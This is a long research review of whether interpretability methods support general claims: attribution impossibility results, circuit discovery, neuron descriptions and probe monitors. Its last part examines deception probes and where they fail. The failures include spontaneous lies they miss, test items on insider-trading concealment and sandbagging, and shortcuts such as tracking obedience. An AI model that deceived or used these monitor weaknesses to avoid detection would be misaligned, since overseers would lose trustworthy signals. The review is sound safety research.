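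They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model responds to a concept chosen by the user.

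Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't been warned, but the ratings suggest a small benefit. People who saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, rated the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3, while people without explanations rated both 4. A one-point drop would probably not stop a hospital from using a faulty model. Participants saw individual explanations, so the study doesn't test whether clustering would have helped them.

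Later work has given mixed answers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective for unknown shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that standard explanation software still has difficulty detecting the more complex shortcuts, so researchers have added tools that help experts analyse its output. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness, and concludes that explanations mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task. This could explain why heatmaps highlight tags that a model ignores.

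### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution methods can be uninformative about how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions φⱼ for an input x add up to the gap between its output and the average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single point:

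Σⱼ φⱼ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives feature j the same attribution it would give for fⱼ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly from its current value, and must decide from the attributions alone. Let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models in which it rises, and b the lowest among all models in which it falls. For any decision rule:

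a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a = b = 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the output is insensitive to a feature.

Two loan models that use only income show why. Both output 0 at zero income and 2 at £40,000, but at £40,000 the first model's output is still rising with income, while the second's peaked at £30,000 and is falling. With zero income as the baseline, any complete method must give income an attribution of f(x) − f(0), which is 2 in both models, even though earning slightly more helps the applicant only in the first. If the method is also linear, the example extends to models with other inputs that have no effect, because income must keep the same attribution.

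The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, which it nearly always does. The second is that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and attributions answer these questions correctly for linear models.

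The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work on the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true answers, then tried to predict these from attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was demanding because each feature was a single pixel.

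These results matter for studies that treat small attributions as proof of irrelevance. For example, research on cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's estimate of survival, but the values alone do not establish this.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not apply to someone who can run the model near the input of interest. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes as one feature moves across a range of width δ. Assume that any real change reaches at least ε somewhere in the range, and that the slope is never steeper than L. The output must then differ from its original value over a stretch at least ε/L wide, so a random query in the range detects the change with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ). The probability that n queries all miss it is at most:

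(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, eleven queries detect the change more than 90% of the time, and they never give a false alarm if the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result and extend it to several features that change together, where the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and the same values, about 20,000 queries are enough. Limiting the slope does not help complete and linear attributions, because the theorem still holds. Queries succeed because they measure the behaviour in question, while an attribution mixes it with the model's behaviour at the baseline.

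Pooling can supply some of the missing information. In the income example, the attribution at £41,000 minus the attribution at £40,000 equals f(41,000) − f(40,000), so it shows whether the score rises. But running the model at the two incomes gives the same answer, and once income interacts with other features, the difference between its attributions may no longer equal the change in output. The theorem is compatible with the guarantee by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that a feature with zero SHAP values throughout the shuffled data has no effect there, because the guarantee uses attributions at every possible point of a distribution and the theorem is about one attribution at one input.

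### How defenders of attribution have replied

Some researchers have responded by dropping one or both of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive, but keeps linearity and builds attributions for complicated models from those for very simple ones. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main reason for avoiding both conditions, so its scores for the parts of an input need not add up to the prediction. The theorem no longer applies to the method, but whether it answers questions about behaviour correctly still has to be tested for each use.

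*Towards trustable SHAP scores* defends a modified form of Shapley values. It changes the function v(S), which assigns a value to each group of revealed features, and argues that the corrected scores are safe to use. *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients as a decent method, acknowledges that people disagree about which axioms, or properties a good method should have, are common sense, and that the field has no standard method.

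*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two columns are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another run a model that relies on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between the two models. Averaging attributions over an ensemble makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes the ensemble and may be wrong about any one member. An auditor of a single deployed model needs faithfulness to that model more than stability.

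### Statistical tests for the words in a prompt

Direct queries are harder to interpret for a language model that gives different responses to the same prompt. If changing a word changes the response, the cause may be the word or chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address this by comparing many responses. Their method needs no access to the model's internals. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, collects responses to the original and altered prompts, and converts each response into an embedding that represents its meaning. It then calculates the energy distance between the two sets of responses:

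E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original response and an altered one, while B and C are the average distances within each set. If the replacement has no effect, E should be close to zero. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The method repeats this for several neighbours and for every occurrence of the word, then averages the distances and the p-values. With 100 tokens, five neighbours per token and 20 responses per prompt, the method would need about 10,000 responses.

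This averaging can hide an effect, just as averaging attributions can. If one replacement changes the responses with a p-value of 0.001 and four others have p-values of 0.5, the average is 0.4, which looks like no effect. Examining each replacement separately would avoid this but require a correction for multiple tests, since about 25 of the 500 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

Rauba and colleagues applied the method to a prompt asking for clinical advice. None of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they take this as confirmation that the model is stable. But a high p-value may only mean there were too few responses to detect an effect. Showing that a word is irrelevant requires an upper limit on the size of its effect, such as a confidence interval that excludes any change large enough to matter to a doctor.

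They also ranked the words of this prompt by importance for seven models and found little agreement. The correlation was 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.44 for the most similar pair. Random variation in the responses may explain part of the disagreement. In a separate test on three prompts, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few responses and stabilized with more.

These averages are all taken over replacements, responses and repeated words within one prompt, so they can support a claim about how a model responds to small changes in that prompt, but not about prompts in general. Rauba and colleagues suggest that future work separate variation within prompts from variation between them. For example, to find out whether clients' names affect a model's advice on contracts, an analyst could sample 200 of the contracts the model will be used on, change the name in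 each, and treat each contract as one observation. The margin of error for the average effect would then reflect differences between contracts, which can't be measured by collecting more responses to a single contract. The analyst should also look at the individual effects, because the average can hide a large effect in a few contracts.

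## Does a circuit averaged over prompts describe how a model does a task?

Researchers also pool local results to support mechanism claims, which name the components that perform a task. The usual procedure, circuit discovery, scores a network's internal connections on many prompts, averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring connections as a single circuit for the whole task. But recent studies disagree about whether a model has one circuit per task, and a component's apparent importance can depend heavily on how researchers intervene on it.

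### From pairs of prompts to a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process each position separately. Each component takes the running total of earlier components' outputs as input, then adds its own output to that total. Circuit researchers treat the components as nodes and draw an edge wherever one component's output can be part of another's input. Pythia-410m, a small open model, has 80,581 such edges.

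Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set out the standard procedure, with verb agreement as one of their tasks:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table" calls for a plural one.
2. Choose an output M to track, such as the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.
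3. For each pair, score every edge by how much M would change if that edge alone carried its activation from the corrupted prompt.
4. Average each edge's scores over all pairs and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.
5. Run the clean prompts again with every other edge fixed at its corrupted activation, and check how much of the behaviour survives.

Patching the edges one by one in step 3 would take more than 80,000 runs per pair for Pythia-410m. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient approximation:

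score(e) ≈ (a₁ − a₀) · ∂M/∂a

Here a₁ and a₀ are the activations that edge e carries for the clean and corrupted prompts. Two forward passes give both activations for every edge, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

A refinement called EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with the average gradient along the path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. Wu and colleagues prove that this can still rank edges in the wrong order, even when their effects simply add up. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1. One branch of the network has activation x and adds x to the output, while another has activation x² and adds 1.2 times its square, or 1.2x⁴. The first branch contributes 1.0 to the change in output and the second contributes 1.2, but EAP-IG scores them 1.0 and 0.8. It underrates the second because it weights all gradients equally, although that branch's activation changes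 most near the end of the path, where the gradient is largest. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changes on that part of the path. This measure, called conductance, gives the correct scores of 1.0 and 1.2. Their proof covers only branches whose outputs add up, so it does not extend to components that interact.

Step 4 averages the scores before taking absolute values, so positive and negative scores can cancel, and the circuit may omit an edge that matters on every prompt.

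Step 5 yields the faithfulness of the circuit:

Φ = [M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]

If the full model's output shifts by 0.80 between the two prompts and the circuit's shifts by 0.72, the faithfulness is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. Unfaithfulness is the distance between faithfulness and 1, here 0.1. Step 5 is a form of confirmatory patching, so it can reveal interactions that the one-at-a-time scores in step 3 miss.

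### How the circuit changes with the prompts

Wu and colleagues first checked whether a new sample of prompts gives the same circuit, using three tasks and four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B). For each task they drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit for each set. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits chosen by conductance scores overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as those chosen by EAP-IG scores, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the instability that earlier researchers reported therefore came from the scoring method.

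Rephrasing the prompts had a much larger effect. The agreement prompts came from 30 templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]". Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, at a size where average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on a task that involves identifying which of two people receives an object.

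An average over both groups depends on the mix of templates. If nine-tenths of the prompts come from the first group, an edge that scores 1 on every prompt in the second group and 0 elsewhere averages only 0.1, and may be left out of the circuit. The circuit can still have high average faithfulness, because the first group also dominates that average.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one prompt into another prompt, and the model then favoured singular verbs. But two groups among 30 templates don't show that the number of circuits keeps growing. If a hundred new templates all fell into the same two groups, two circuits might cover the task well. Researchers could test this by adding templates and counting how often a new group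 appears.

One proposed remedy is to train models with few nonzero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for two unrelated programming tasks. The models may simply reuse the same components for many purposes.

Faithfulness also varies from prompt to prompt. One agreement prompt had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most prompts from the same template scored low. As Wu and colleagues enlarged the circuit for one prompt, its unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80. They attribute most extreme scores to the metric's denominator, which is the shift in the full model's output between the prompts. If that output shifts by only 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two shifts differ by only two percentage points. In their data, the full model's output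 usually barely shifted on the prompts with the worst scores, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be small there.

Dividing the circuit's average shift by the model's average shift would avoid these extremes, but it could hide failures. If the full model shifts the output by 1 on each of two prompts, a circuit that shifts it by 0 on one and by 2 on the other would get a perfect score. Reporting the distribution of absolute gaps alongside the ratio avoids both problems.

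### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They tested five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and three repeats of each combination gave 75 circuits.

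The circuits came from ACDC, a method that tests edges in turn and discards each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 54% of their edges. But the index for repeats within the same band was only 0.385, so nearly all the difference between circuits arose without any change in word frequency.

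Bayat Makou and colleagues then compared what the circuits do:

- **Repeats within a band.** In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three repeats. Yet circuits tested on another repeat's prompts kept 99% or more of their accuracy, on average, in every model.
- **Edges found in only one band.** The researchers added these to the core of edges that all five conditions share. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where they found the edges and by 0.733 on the other conditions.
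- **Internal states.** They copied activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied content at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for two prompts from the same band.

They conclude that the circuits look specialised but implement one computation. As a control, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same tests detected this difference, which supports the conclusion by showing that the tests can find separate mechanisms where these exist. A smaller replication on verb agreement, again varying only word frequency, suggested the same conclusion.

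The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That seems likely, since the pattern did not recur in the agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Even if size explains the gap, the choice of prompts can determine whether a circuit works well on the rest of the distribution.

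### What would decide between them

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one varies the sentence and the other varies how common its words are. The noise between repeats doesn't explain the two template groups, because it would also make circuits differ within a group, and Wu and colleagues found substantial overlap within groups and almost none between them.

The position of the subject noun may explain the template groups. After "The farmers that the author", the verb must agree with the last word, so the model already has the relevant noun at the position where it predicts the verb. After "The author from the villages", an attention head has to bring information about "author" forward from an earlier position. The second case therefore takes an extra step, even though one grammatical rule can describe both. If the template groups follow this division, they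 reflect a real difference in computation.

Comparing edges can't settle whether two template groups, A and B, use the same mechanism. The methods that Bayat Makou and colleagues used could, if researchers applied them to the templates:

| Test | Expected with one mechanism | Expected with separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's circuit on B's prompts | It works about as well as B's own circuit | It fails |
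| Disable the edges found only in A's circuit | Performance changes about equally on A and B | Only A's prompts suffer |
| Copy an activation from an A prompt into a B prompt | The output follows the copied content | The output does not follow it |

The circuits should be of similar size, because a large circuit may transfer well by containing both mechanisms. The tests also need to keep only the selected edges. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. In the copying task, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so almost any circuit would have appeared to transfer.

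The answer may also depend on the claim. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which one attention head keeps its overall role across templates but carries different signals. A claim that this head performs the last step of the task could then hold for all the templates, while a claim about what it reads would need a separate version for each.

### Backup components

A network can also compensate for an intervention while it runs. As Bayat Makou and colleagues recount, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that disabling an important attention head may cause other heads downstream to contribute more, and named this the Hydra effect. Other researchers had already seen such backup heads in GPT-2 small. Because of this self-repair, ablating a single component understates its importance.

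Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup head adds 2 only when the main head is disabled. Disabling the main head alone lowers the score by 1, and disabling the backup alone changes nothing. These effects add up to 1, but disabling both heads lowers the score by 3. Researchers can measure the main head's direct contribution, the full 3, by disabling it while holding the backup at its original activation. The drop of 1 is still the correct measure of what happens if only the main head fails.

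Redundancy can also explain why different runs of ACDC give different circuits. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC can remove whichever it tries first, and then has to keep the other. A small change in the prompts may change which edge it keeps without changing what the circuit computes. A method that patches each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring edges could discard both, since neither seems to matter while the other is intact.

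### Swapping an activation or deleting it

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied the formula for total indices to a network's components. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one attention group and one MLP block for each of its 12 layers, and gave it factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The output Y is the score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. For each group, they made two changes at the last position of the prompt. One replaces the group's output with its output on another prompt, the donor, and the other replaces it with zero. Each change gets an index:

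T_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

T_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

The first layer's MLP block ranked 9th of the 24 groups by deletion, 11th by how directly its output favours the correct answer, and 13th by a gradient approximation to patching, all standard importance scores. It ranked first by T_swap. When Guo and colleagues replaced the block's output on the Yahoo prompt with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place among the model's predictions.

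The two indices can differ for the same component. Suppose a component adds a number h to the output, where h has mean m and variance v across prompts. Deleting the component changes the output by h, so the average squared change is m² + v. Replacing h with its value from an unrelated prompt gives an average squared change of 2v. A component that always adds 5 therefore has a large deletion index but a swap index of zero. If it instead adds 1 or −1 with equal probability, its swap index is twice its deletion index.

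In this simple model, the swap index is at most twice the deletion index. Guo and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.31 for the first MLP block. Unless sampling error explains the excess, wrong information from this block must also disrupt later layers in ways that simple addition does not capture. To test the role of later layers, they repeated the swap while holding late attention and MLP outputs at their original values, which removed 82% of the swap's effect.

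They also varied what the donor prompt had in common with the original. When the donor had a different subject and a different relation (such as "is owned by"), the first MLP block's swap index was 0.214. It fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same. So the block seems to carry information mainly about the relation. This may be partly because the swap acts much like changing the word itself. In the Yahoo example, it replaces the block's output for "by" with its output for "in", and only one layer of attention precedes the block.

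The ranking also depends on the task. When the model had to work out which of two people receives an object, deleting the first MLP block was more disruptive than swapping its output, while late attention layers showed the largest margin by which swapping was more disruptive than deletion. For factual prompts, the most important component was also early in a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it was the first layer's attention group.

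A claim that a block is important therefore has to specify whether researchers deleted the block's output or swapped it, where any replacement came from, and which output they measured. Deletion is the relevant test for someone who plans to remove a block, and swapping is the relevant test for someone who wants to know what information it carries. Even for removal, the effects of deleting blocks one at a time can poorly predict the effect of deleting several together. When Guo and colleagues kept only the two groups with the highest swap indices and set the other 22 to zero, the model got 70.0% of factual answers right, compared with 57.4% when they kept the two groups that ranked highest by deletion.

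Claims about whole circuits also depend on the intervention. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly replaced excluded activations with values from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, the accuracy of circuits in models with 410 million or more parameters fell nearly to chance. These circuits can perform the copying task only if the rest of the network supplies ordinary activations.

A true total index can't exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 suggests that the intervention has pushed the model into states that normal prompts do not produce. For example, a deletion that lowers every output by two standard deviations has an index of 4/2 = 2. Guo and colleagues found an index above 1 for 3 of 72 groups across the three tasks they ran on GPT-2 small. They left these groups out of their interpretation. All three were in the first layer, and none was in the factual task.

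An unrealistic intervention can still give an index below 1. For example, lowering every output by one standard deviation gives an index of 0.5, even if normal variation in the component has no effect. Even the swap index only approximates a total index, because a network's components depend on one another. To keep the swapped activation plausible, Guo and colleagues chose each donor from the ten most similar prompts, judged by the output and by how much each layer contributes to it. They prove that the remaining error is small if the swap is close to a true resampling and the components are nearly independent, but near-independence is a strong assumption for layers that take other layers' outputs as input.

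### What a single neuron does

A circuit is easier to understand if its parts have clear meanings. The smallest natural parts are neurons, the units inside an MLP block. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons are about as compact as circuits built from learned features. Researchers obtain learned features by training a second model to break activations into interpretable pieces.

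Researchers usually describe a neuron by what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. This is another way of pooling local observations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. In their post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite this as one reason many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons. They argue that neurons look more consistent if we examine what they add to the model's output.

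One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely, both when a prompt asks about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only texts about computer security would probably link the neuron to passwords, and someone who saw only religious texts would probably link it to the Bible. An automated description based on the texts that activate it does not mention John. But the neuron's output is its activation multiplied by the same list of numbers from the model's weights, so the direction of its direct contribution can't change with the dataset, apart from its sign. How often the neuron fires and how later layers use its output can change.

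Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Testing such neurons one at a time would understate their importance, as it does with backup heads.

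From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that the 90% depends on how closely related two uses must be to count as one job, and on how many weak activations the audit includes. One neuron, for example, activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. For strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

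These figures don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues. A dataset with no mention of the Titanic would show only the weaker activations, and an analyst might reasonably conclude that the neuron responds to steamships. A description is therefore most reliable when the dataset includes the texts that strongly activate the neuron.

A good description of a neuron should predict its behaviour on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but it does not show that they can be used to detect rare activations accurately. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the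 second model wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one that activates the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, leaving some always-active neurons untouched. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports a claim about typical text, but the error could have risen much more on a few inputs.

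Even if every neuron has a clear description, a person tracing one prediction may still have a great deal to understand, and has more neurons to follow in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

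### Graphs of a single prompt

If circuits differ between prompts, researchers can avoid averaging by tracing each prompt separately. Anthropic (2025) describes a method in which researchers first identify interpretable features and then trace how these interact to produce an output. The result for each prompt is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges represent their influence on one another.

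A graph like this can support the claim that the model reached its answer by a certain route on this prompt, provided that intervening on the features changes the answer as the graph predicts. It does not show how often the model takes that route. Anthropic's own account of the method, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), warns that even on individual prompts, some of what the graphs show may come from the tools and not from the model. It also reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method must improve before it can handle the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning.

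The time each graph takes matters for any claim about a distribution. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model uses a particular route to answer arithmetic questions. A random sample of 200 questions would be enough to estimate the share to within about seven percentage points, but at three hours each, the graphs would take 600 hours. A faster plan is to study a few graphs closely, form a hypothesis about which features define the route, and then intervene on those features automatically across thousands of sampled questions to see how widely the hypothesis holds.

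Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work with a nearer benefit for safety, such as monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. A local explanation can be enough to show why a model acted as it did in one incident, because the claim concerns only that case. A monitor needs evidence about the whole distribution, because it has to work on inputs that its developers have not seen.

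## Do probes trained on some inputs support claims about others?

Developers often use probes as monitors because a language model computes its activations anyway, and reading them takes little extra computation. Suppose a company runs a probe for harmful requests on all its traffic, and the probe flags 1.5% of conversations. To report this as the share of harmful conversations, the company has to assume that the probe detects harmfulness itself rather than a correlated feature, and that its error rates on live traffic match those measured in testing. Both assumptions often fail when the inputs change, and when harmful requests are rare, a small rise in the false alarm rate can account for most of the flags.

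### From activations to a flag rate

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind compare many designs. The simplest averages over all n tokens of a prompt, where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j in one layer:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b

Training adjusts only w and b, using prompts with known labels. It pushes σ(s), the score rescaled to between 0 and 1, towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones. The probe flags a prompt if σ(s) exceeds a threshold, and the flag rate is the share of traffic it flags. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

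Many studies report the AUC instead, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe can keep a high AUC on new data even when its old threshold misclassifies many examples, because all the scores may have shifted up or down together.

### What the model uses

Testing whether the model uses a property that a probe can decode requires an intervention, such as patching or steering. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared probing with steering in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using some prompts that instructed the model to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive to do so.

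Probes detected spontaneous deception best at one position in the text, but the best directions for controlling it came from another. A probe on the response tokens reached 93% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deceptive and honest cases). A probe on the last token of the prompt, just before the response, reached only 53%, barely better than guessing. Yet directions taken from that last prompt token worked best for steering. Subtracting the direction derived from spontaneous fabrication made 86% of fabricated responses honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The sample of fabricated responses was small, but the gap is wide.

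Successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the direction either, since Luikham applied it at every token across 14 layers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on deceptive AI, points out that a feature that fails to steer a model can still help to detect a behaviour, though the failure weakens any claim about mechanism. A probe used for monitoring needs only a correlation that holds on the inputs it will receive.

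### Deception probes and new kinds of deception

Much recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training examples, which paired simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The model's response, such as "The blue whale is the…", was the same under both instructions, and the probe learned to tell which instruction came before it. Training left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true. The probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging), but it also flagged some completely honest responses.

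Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. They then tried 57 other pairs of instructions, including some for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
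| Best probe for each dataset, chosen from its results there | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because achieving it requires knowing in advance which probe will do best on each dataset. Picking the best of many probes also selects partly for luck. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in two, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the original probe for 12 kinds but ranked among the top three for only 8. Matching a probe to a known threat therefore seems to help, but a company monitoring all its traffic may not know which kind of deception to expect.

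Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the weak results do not mean that the activations lacked the information. On one dataset, which pressures the model to lie about facts it knows, the original probe's AUC was 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

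Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings to find out what drives performance. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC (71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B), compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive. But a probe that responded to the tone or wording of the instructions could produce the same pattern, so the result is better evidence about how to build a probe than about what the probe detects.

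A pooled AUC can also be high when a detector fails completely on the cases of most interest. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Only 9% and 4% of the deceptive responses in their respective test sets were spontaneous rather than instructed, and the detectors barely distinguished the spontaneous ones from truthful answers. A detector that separated instructed lies perfectly from truthful answers but scored spontaneous lies at random would still have AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.98 on these test sets.

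Luikham's results were better. In the best of several configurations, a probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% balanced accuracy on spontaneous deception. But when the probe also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, it correctly identified only 16% of fabrications. Training on spontaneous deception transferred better, reaching 98% accuracy on instructed deception.

Deception probes may fail to transfer because they learn shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets, each of which separates truth from something else a probe might track. In one, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it, so a probe that tracks obedience will score the wrong answer as more truthful. The other datasets separate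 truth from what the model is likely to say and from what a character in the prompt believes. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts plus examples in which answers conflict with instructions, passed all three. The same team designed the probe and the tests, so the probe may still rely on shortcuts that the tests don't cover.

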